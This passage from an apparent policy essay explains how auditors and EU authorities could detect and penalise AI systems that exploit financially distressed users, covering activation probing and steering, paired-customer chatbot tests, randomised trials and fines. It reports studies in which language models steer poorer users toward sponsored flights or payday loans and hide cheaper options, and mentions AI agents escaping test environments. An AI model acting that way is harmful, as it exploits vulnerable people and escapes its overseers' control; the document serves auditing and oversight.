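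A shopping assistant can have information about a user's finances without making much use of it. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B had almost the same small gap on flights, $13 and $14. But Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found the information and then barely used it. A probe would probably have detected information about the user's wealth in GPT-5-nano, and an investigator who relied on that result alone would have wrongly accused it of exploitation.

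The way to test for use is to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a fixed list of numbers, *v*, to the activations while the chatbot was answering:

new *x* = *x* + 8*v*

Adding the direction *v*, which came from a probe, made the chatbot respond as if the user had high or low status. Researchers tried this on 30 questions whose answers might depend on status. GPT-4 then read each pair of answers and correctly identified the one for the richer user in 29 of the 30 pairs (97%). When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the unaltered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

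The chatbot's answer about Hawaii resembles the way the lender hid the cheap loan, since in both cases someone doesn't learn of an option. But the experiment shows only that the representation *can* change answers. The researchers chose the strength of 8, which may have pushed the activations further than an ordinary conversation would.

Removing the representation gives better evidence about ordinary behaviour. If *v* has a length of 1, an investigator can subtract the part of the activations that points in its direction:

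new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

Suppose the lender's chatbot normally stresses speed when a customer mentions an eviction. If it stops doing so after the investigator removes the information, but otherwise answers as before, its usual pitch depended on that information. The investigator should also remove a random direction of the same kind, to check that the pitch doesn't change merely because the chatbot has stopped working properly. If the pitch stays the same when the information is removed, either the chatbot didn't use it or another copy remains elsewhere in the chatbot.

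This work requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A lender that rents a model over the internet doesn't have them, so the model's developer would have to run the tests. The lender's website is easier to study because the model behind it has only a few inputs, which an investigator can change directly.

### Comparing the offer with what the person wanted

An auditor who finds that people in distress get a different offer needs a baseline to judge whether that offer is against their interest. The clearest baseline is what the customer asked for. When Priyanshu and colleagues had invented users ask for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights costing $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. A preference for comfort can't justify the extra $208, because the users had asked for the lowest price. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude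 Opus 4.8.

An auditor could have two customers ask a lender's chatbot for the loan with the lowest total cost, with only one of them mentioning an eviction. If the chatbot recommends a more expensive loan to that customer, the recommendation goes against their request. But if the customer also says they need the money tonight, a faster, more expensive loan may be the right recommendation.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when a company has a reason to recommend the worse deal. They told 23 models to favour sponsored airlines, whose tickets cost nearly twice as much, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. Most models recommended the sponsored flight somewhat less often to customers who seemed poor than to those who seemed well off. The averages across all the models were 48.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

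Another test measured how often a model brought up a sponsored flight after the customer had already chosen a different one. When told to reason step by step, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored flight to 53% of disadvantaged customers and 31% of privileged ones. An average across all the models would have hidden this gap, so an auditor has to test the system a firm uses, with the instructions the firm gives it.

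The same researchers also had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote payday lenders when that was necessary for the customer's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Wu and colleagues treat the loans as harmful, though the Indiana study suggests that experienced borrowers may benefit from access to them. The test had no comparison customer with healthy finances, so it shows that most of the models would recommend an expensive loan to someone in distress, but not that the distress made them more likely to.

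Small changes in what the customer writes can reverse such results. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and added short requests that a user could make. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. This helps customers who know what to ask for, but an auditor whose invented customers all asked careful questions would greatly underestimate how often a panicked customer receives sponsored recommendations.

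A person's circumstances can also turn good general advice into bad advice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) includes a test profile of a single parent who earns $18,000 a year from irregular work and has no savings and $3,500 of expensive credit card debt. Investing a little each month is reasonable advice for most people, but this parent would usually do better to repay the card. If an auditor asks experts or another model to judge a chatbot's replies, the judges need to see the customer's situation too.

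Complaints are a poor substitute for these comparisons because people may not notice that a system is steering them. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that people struggled to notice ads inside a chatbot's answers and preferred answers with unlabelled ads. A borrower who never learns of the cheap loan has even less reason to complain.

### Switching the personalisation off

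An auditor can test whether the system changes what people do by comparing it with a version that doesn't personalise anything. In a randomised trial, half the visitors get the lender's usual page, and the other half get a page showing both loans with their total costs. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in every other way. In the earlier example, 30% of night-time visitors took the expensive loan on the usual page, and 12% would have taken it on the other page.

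To detect an effect that large, the trial would need fewer than 80 night-time visitors in each group by the formula above, compared with 1,860 for the difference between 6% and 4%. A lender would therefore have trouble defending a claim that it had too few customers to run the test.

The page with both loans remains the best comparison for testing material distortion, although "switched off" can mean other things. The lender might prefer to compare its page with one that shows everyone the expensive loan, which would make the personalised version look generous. A page that picks a loan at random would isolate the effect of the model's choice, but it would still hide one loan from every visitor.

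Lenders have little reason to publish the results of such trials, and the best published ones concern other products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, used two experiments with 2,012 participants to test whether a chatbot could sell people sponsored e-books. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), many more people chose the sponsored books when a chatbot actively tried to persuade them than when the books were placed in ordinary search results.

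Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1, a simple test of regret. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book, so the chatbot changed their choices without making them noticeably less satisfied. But an e-book costs little and its buyer has nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to people who take an £80 loan and later can't pay their rent.

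*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) measured what people did with their own money. In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group read about past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes, a third did both, and the last did neither. The assistant usually advised cutting back, and the conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The lender could use the same four-group design to measure the effects of its chatbot's content and timing separately, by varying whether the pitch responds to distress and whether the total cost comes first.

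Such a trial raises an ethical problem, because some people in distress will see a page that may harm them. But the lender already shows that page to all of them, so the trial reduces the number who see it. The auditor can also stop the trial once the answer is clear.

### Following borrowers afterwards

To measure harm, an auditor needs to know what happened to people after they visited the site. The lender's records cover only its own loans, but a credit bureau can match the lender's visitors to their credit files, look up later missed payments and new debts, and return results for each group without giving the lender anyone's record.

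Comparing people who took the expensive loan with people who took the cheap one would be misleading, because the first group was in more financial trouble to begin with. If the auditor has run a randomized trial, the fair comparison is between everyone who got the usual page and everyone who got the page with both loans, including those who didn't borrow. Leaving them out would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the two pages may attract different borrowers.

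Measuring harm across all visitors dilutes the effect, because the page changes only some of their decisions. Suppose the usual page leads 18 in every 100 visitors to take the expensive loan they would not otherwise have taken, and one in ten of those 18 misses a rent payment as a result. If 20% of visitors would have missed a payment anyway, the share who miss one rises from 20% to 21.8%. Detecting that increase takes about 8,000 people in each group, a hundred times as many as detecting the change in decisions. An authority may therefore have strong evidence of distortion long before it has any evidence of harm.

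If nobody has run a trial, the lender's records may allow a similar comparison. Some visitors will have predicted acceptance rates of, say, 15.1% for the expensive loan and 15.0% for the cheap one, and others will have the reverse. These two groups are nearly identical but saw different loans, so comparing what happened to them shows the effect of the offer. The result applies only to visitors whose two predictions are nearly equal, which excludes the night-time visitors, whose predictions are 30% and 20%.

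Credit files omit many payday loans and any hardship that doesn't lead to a missed payment, so an auditor may need to add a survey.

### When need and desperation produce the same pattern

Suppose two lenders each show a fast, expensive loan to 60% of visitors in distress and 10% of everyone else. One lender's model has learned to recognise people who need money tonight, while the other's has learned to recognise people who can't refuse because no other lender will serve them. Paired accounts and an audit of advertisements would each give the same result for both lenders. A probe might find a representation of distress in both models, and removing it might change both lenders' offers.

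Other evidence can sometimes separate them:

| Evidence | If the model follows need | If the model follows inability to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same urgent need, some of whom have other lenders | All get the fast loan | Those with other lenders get the cheap loan |
| A chance to switch to the cheap loan before the money goes out | Few switch | Many switch, if they could have waited |
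| Missed payments after a randomised trial | No higher on the usual page | Higher on the usual page |
| Hiding the signals of distress from the model | Some people get money too late | Borrowers pay less and do no worse |

The most direct test compares people with equal need, and it is easiest to run on a chatbot. An auditor can invent two customers who both need £200 by morning for a broken boiler, and have one of them mention a credit union that would also lend. If only the customer with no alternative gets the expensive loan, need can't explain the difference. The website gives visitors no way to mention other lenders, so an auditor would have to study real visitors and use credit records to estimate what else they could have borrowed.

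A test of regret depends on timing. The day after taking a fast loan, almost anyone would be glad to replace it with a cheaper one, even if they had needed the money that night. The auditor should therefore mention the cheaper, slower loan after the customer has chosen but before the lender pays out. Customers will then switch if they can wait for the money, but most who face eviction in the morning will keep the fast loan.

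Default rates alone are weak evidence of exploitation. People without other options are often riskier borrowers, so many may default even when a lender serves a real need. Desperate borrowers may also repay an exploitative lender before they pay for food, which keeps defaults low. A randomised trial removes most of this problem because both groups start with the same risks.

This evidence helps little if need and inability to refuse nearly always occur in the same people. Someone who will lose their home tomorrow and can't borrow anywhere else both needs the loan and can't refuse it. To tell the two lenders apart, an auditor needs people with only one of these problems. If such people make up 1% of visitors, finding 1,860 of them would take 186,000 visits.

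No test of the model would reveal an overcharge when a lender sells only one loan, and sells it only to people in this position. There is no cheaper loan for them to switch to, and hiding the signals of distress from the model would leave some of them with no loan at all. They may repay on time and say that they would borrow again, even if they were overcharged by £28 as in the earlier example. An authority could find the overcharge only by examining costs.

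## Who enforces the bans and with what result

Unlike an outside auditor, a public authority can often make a lender disclose its costs and the page designs it rejected. Under the AI Act, the enforcer is usually a national market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can order a firm to correct or withdraw them.

### From complaint to decision

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A borrower in Dublin who learns from a friend that the hypothetical lender also offers a cheaper loan could therefore complain, and so could a debt charity whose clients repeatedly report the same experience. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account but doesn't give the borrower a right to a decision.

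*EU AI Act in Ireland* (Pollock, 2025) reports that Ireland gave 15 authorities responsibility for the Act, including the Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission. It isn't obvious which of them would take this case. The Act assigns financial institutions' AI systems to financial supervisors only if the systems are high-risk. This category carries extra duties and includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The lender's model predicts who will accept a loan, so it probably isn't high-risk.

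Whether a system is high-risk also affects what the authority can demand. The European Commission lists documentation, data sets and source code, but the Act's specific rules on data sets and source code cover only high-risk systems. For the lender's model, the authority would rely mostly on the EU's general market surveillance law, which lets it demand documents and technical data, and access software where necessary to check compliance. It could ask for the system's objective and the results of past experiments with the page. But the lender may have no record of which loan it showed to whom, because the Act's logging duties also cover only high-risk systems.

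If the authority finds a breach, it can order the lender to correct or withdraw the system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*. It can also impose a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €40 million risks a fine of at most €2.8 million.

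If the lender also operates in other EU countries, Article 79 requires the Irish authority to inform those countries and the European Commission. If the lender ignores an order, the authority can restrict the system in Ireland and notify the other countries and the Commission, which have 30 days to object in a case about a banned practice. If none of them objects, the other countries must also take suitable measures. If one does, the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification whether the Irish measure was justified.

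This procedure coordinates restrictions on an AI system but doesn't put one authority in charge of the whole case. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, contrasts it with the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. Marcelin also notes researchers' concern that decentralisation could make enforcement of the AI Act uneven.

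### Cases for the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, handles some cases directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If the lender rented a finished sales chatbot from such a company, the AI Office would normally supervise that company, and a national authority would supervise the lender. If the lender built its own chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority would handle the whole case. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes exceptions for some financial institutions' systems.

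The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines. A complaint about how ChatGPT selects loan advertisements would therefore go to the AI Office. The investigation would normally start with the risk assessment that OpenAI has to make under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But under the EU's amending law, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so a company could keep an admission made in one investigation out of the other.

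A national authority can ask the AI Office to take up a case. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it declines. Members of the public can complain through an online tool, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a confidential one, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

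The detailed procedure for the AI Office's cases on AI systems was still a draft in November. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft's rules on access to the case file and on limitation periods, after which the AI Office can no longer act. But the Institute wanted equal treatment over procedural time limits and stronger protection for third parties who supply information. A debt charity or a lender's former employee might need that protection.

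### When enforcement began

The ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules that give authorities the power to enforce it apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Act's article on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, but the chapter on complaints and investigations did not take effect then.

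Some websites reported fines or formal notices under the Act in early 2026. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the official dates, and believing them would require at least an announcement from the authority itself. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, the bans have direct effect, so people harmed by a banned system, such as borrowers, could ask a national court for an injunction during the gap without waiting for an authority to act.

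### Countries without an authority

Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, the market surveillance authority and the body that approves independent assessors of high-risk systems. Another 12 had only draft laws, announcements or one of the two kinds of authority, and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker.

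Other counts differ because they measure different things. Marcelin reported that the European Commission's official list had contact points for only eight countries in March, and that three of those were awaiting final national adoption. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) surveyed the 27 Member States and three neighbouring countries and found 41 market surveillance authorities. The survey, published on 1 September, includes bodies identified from national documents but not yet on the Commission's lists. It still classed Bulgaria's arrangements as undefined.

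These counts can be uncertain. The tracker lists Denmark among the nine, under a law in force since August 2025, but on 6 August 2026 the newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The article begins with the new duty to label chatbots and deepfakes, so it may concern different rules from those the 2025 law covered.

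A borrower in a country with no enforcement authority has nobody to complain to under the Act unless the AI Office is responsible for the case. A lender could also choose to launch its system in such a country first.

### No decision on exploitation so far

No authority appears to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(b) by early December 2026. The headline of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at AI labs as the Act's first test. In December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents escaped from test environments. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and adds that proceedings could open in December or January. The cases concern the rules for general-purpose models, which carry a maximum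 fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

National authorities may have begun investigations that they haven't made public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Member States shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives. Four months is also a short time to investigate a company, give it a hearing and reach a decision. The lack of decisions is therefore very weak evidence of how often firms break the ban.

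Lenders and authorities have no precedent to follow. When the European Commission asked Member States whether the list of bans needed changing, most of those at the meeting saw no need, partly because they had little practical experience to judge by. The two bans added in 2026 came instead from public alarm about sexual deepfakes.

A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by Uuk, found that shortages of staff and money had also hampered enforcement, and that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office prefers to begin supervising general-purpose models with "technical compliance dialogues". If authorities handled exploitation the same way, they might get some systems fixed quickly, but other firms would learn nothing about where the limits are.

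### Other enforcers

Several bodies besides those enforcing the AI Act could act to protect the lender's customers, and most of them have been doing this kind of work for decades.

| Enforcer | Advantage in the lender's case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer authorities | Need no proof of significant harm or that the software is AI | Must show that the page distorted decisions |
| Financial regulators | Can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint | Usually have no power over shops or games companies |
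| Data protection authorities | Can order a firm to stop using data or erase it, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Must find a breach in the use of data, and debt isn't a special category |
| US state attorneys general | Can enforce the federal ban on abusive practices as well as state law | Budgets and priorities vary between states |
| Private claimants | Can seek compensation, whatever the authorities' priorities | Seldom know what the system showed to other people |

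Financial regulators seem best placed to deal with the hypothetical lender, because they can ask for its costs, repayment records and sales targets together. A data protection authority might be able to act against a company that sold lists of people in arrears but never lent money. Having several enforcers also means that others may still act if a state or federal agency scales back enforcement, as the CFPB did in 2025.

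A borrower who has lost £28 won't usually hire a lawyer. An EU directive on representative actions, which covers the AI Act, lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. This solves the problem of small claims, but an organisation still needs evidence that the system treated the group worse. The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament now want to add liability rules to the AI Act.

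### Three concluded cases

All three cases below involved firms that profited from people short of money. None concerned a modern AI model, and two ended in settlements.

The first case is the CFPB's action against the payday lender ACE Cash Express. The CFPB found ACE's practices through an examination and a follow-up investigation. The evidence included a circular diagram of repeat borrowing in the company's training manual. Under the 2014 settlement, ACE paid $5 million in refunds and a $5 million penalty. The refunds covered payments made between March 2011 and September 2012, so even the latest of these payments came almost two years before the order.

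The FTC sued LeapLab, a data broker, in December 2014 for selling payday loan applications. The applications, which LeapLab had bought, included people's bank account numbers. According to the FTC, LeapLab sold about 95% of them for around 50 cents each to buyers who weren't lenders, and one buyer used the details to take money from applicants' accounts. The low price and the fact that the buyers weren't lenders were evidence that they had no legitimate need for the data. A settlement announced in February 2016 banned the defendants from selling sensitive personal information and required them to destroy the data they held. It also imposed a $5.7 million judgment, but suspended payment because the defendants couldn't afford it.

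*Compass Banca*, the case about loans sold together with insurance, took much longer. The Italian competition authority based its case on customers' mistaken belief that they had to buy the insurance. It fined the company €4.7 million in 2019, but the Court of Justice didn't rule until November 2024, and the case then had to return to Italy for a decision on the fine.

In each of these cases, investigators had evidence that an ordinary person could understand: a drawing, a price or a customer's mistaken belief. The hypothetical lender's model would leave no such evidence. The closest equivalent to ACE's diagram would be an internal experiment in which a fairer page earned less money, and an authority would have to know about the experiment to ask for it.

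### What the Digital Fairness Act package would add

At present, the European Commission mainly coordinates national authorities. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act and a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, it could itself investigate some breaches of consumer law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is the main reason for replacing the current Directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

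The Commission's powers would cover "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current cooperation rules, these are practices that affect at least two-thirds of Member States, together representing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that test, a large shopping platform's practices could qualify, but national authorities would still handle those of a lender operating only in Ireland and the Netherlands.

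The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases handled nationally, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover is unknown. For a lender with a turnover of €50 million in Ireland and the Netherlands, the maximum would have to be at least €2 million.

A 6% fine is lower than the AI Act's maximum for every size of firm. The package would add more by making cases easier to prove, since an authority could use the new rules on deceptive interfaces without showing significant harm. It would also give cross-border cases a single investigator. Neither change would help much against loan advertising aimed openly at people in arrears, which the proposal doesn't ban.

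### When a fine deters

Suppose a firm gains €10 million from exploiting people in distress and risks a fine of at most €35 million. If *p* is the probability that it pays the full fine, its expected profit is

€10 million − *p* × €35 million

The practice stops being profitable on average when *p* exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. That probability depends on an authority finding the practice, proving every element of the ban and imposing the maximum fine. If the authority has a 50% chance of finding the practice and a 50% chance of then proving the violation, the firm faces a 25% chance of a fine and still profits on average.

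Even the 29% figure understates the required probability, because authorities rarely impose the maximum fine. If the firm expects to pay half of it, the required probability doubles to 57%. Delay also raises the probability needed. If a firm discounts future payments at 8% a year, a €35 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a cost of €23.8 million today, and the probability would have to exceed 42%. Five years is roughly the time between the *Compass Banca* fine and the Court of Justice's ruling.

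Recovering the firm's gains strengthens deterrence. If the firm must give back the €10 million as well as pay the €35 million, it breaks even when the chance of being penalised is 10/45, or about 22%. Refunds to customers, like those in the ACE case, would have the same effect and repair some of the harm.

The fine may not deter a small lender even if it is certain to be imposed. A lender with a turnover of €40 million faces a maximum fine of €2.8 million, so if it earned €1 million a year from exploitation, it would be ahead after three years. The lower ceiling protects small firms from ruin over an honest mistake, but in a case like this, deterrence also requires the lender to repay its gains.

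This calculation leaves out bad publicity, orders to stop and the loss of a licence, which firms also fear. For a lender that depends on a licence, the risk of losing it could easily outweigh the fine. The calculation works best for comparing policies. For example, doubling the chance of detection raises expected fines as much as doubling the maximum fine, if authorities impose the maximum.

### Making a system's effects easier to prove

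Exploitation is difficult to detect when a system infers financial distress from proxies. Lawmakers could respond by requiring the firm to explain a suspicious pattern. EU discrimination law already works in a similar way. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none.

In the earlier example, visitors in distress were almost five times as likely as others to see the expensive loan. A law could let the authority ask the lender for an explanation when this ratio is above, say, two. The lender could respond by showing that most of the distressed visitors still chose the fast loan when they saw both. A lender serving a real need should be able to show this fairly easily, whereas an authority might spend months trying to show the opposite from outside.

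The objection to shifting the burden of proof is that a firm could be punished because it failed to prove its innocence. This is a serious problem for large fines, and Member States can make some penalties under the AI Act criminal. It is much less serious for an order to change a web page. Lawmakers could therefore shift the burden for corrective orders and refunds, but still require the authority to prove its case before imposing a fine.

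Shifting the burden of proof to the lender would still require data, so the lender would need to log what it offered each visitor, which alternatives the system rejected and which model version made the choice. Storage would cost very little, since 10,000 visits a day at 2 kilobytes each take up about 7 gigabytes a year. Engineers' time would cost more, and a small firm might reasonably ask for a standard format or a simpler logging requirement.

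Privacy is the more difficult objection to logging. A data broker would like to buy a record of who was reading about eviction at two in the morning. The lender could replace names with codes, restrict access and delete the entries after a fixed period, but the period can't be too short. The Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the ACE and LeapLab cases both took more than a year. A lender that showed everyone the same page with both loans would have no personalised offers to log, which gives firms a reason to choose that design.

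### Letting researchers in

Researchers could find patterns that overworked authorities miss. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, but it doesn't cover an ordinary lender's website. Extending this access to lenders' data would raise the same privacy problem as the logs, and firms would also object that rivals could learn how their models work.

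Researchers could usually run their analysis on a secure system that holds the data and the model, and receive only results for large groups. An authority could also hold the key that links the logs to credit records. This arrangement protects trade secrets fairly well, though someone has to pay for it and check each result before release. A firm's claim to secrecy is weakest for its offers, which it has already shown to individual customers.

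The Digital Omnibus now lets firms that use AI systems outside the high-risk category process sensitive data, such as health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help the lender find out whether its system targets people who are ill, but the European Union's safeguards still apply, and the lender doesn't have to run the test.

### Orders to delete or retrain a model

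An authority that has proved exploitation must also stop the system from exploiting people again. The FTC has sometimes required firms to delete models as well as data. For example, its 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum required the company to delete face recognition technology it had developed using customers' photos.

Deletion works well when a firm obtained its data wrongfully, but less well for the hypothetical lender, whose data may be lawful. If the lender deletes its model and trains a new one on the same records, still aiming to maximise accepted loans, the new model will probably learn the same pattern. Removing the data on reading about rent arrears wouldn't prevent this, because the phone and the time of visit would remain as proxies.

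An effective order would have to make the lender change the objective or the page, and then require a randomised test before the lender could personalise its offers again. Retraining a small model like this one costs little, but retraining a large language model can be expensive and would affect customers who have nothing to do with lending. For a sales chatbot, an authority should therefore first consider changing the chatbot's instructions or blocking particular sales tactics.

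Deletion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If the lender erased its offer records on the day of the order, nobody could work out which borrowers had paid £80 because the site hid the cheaper loan. The authority would need to ensure that a sealed copy was kept until those borrowers had been refunded.
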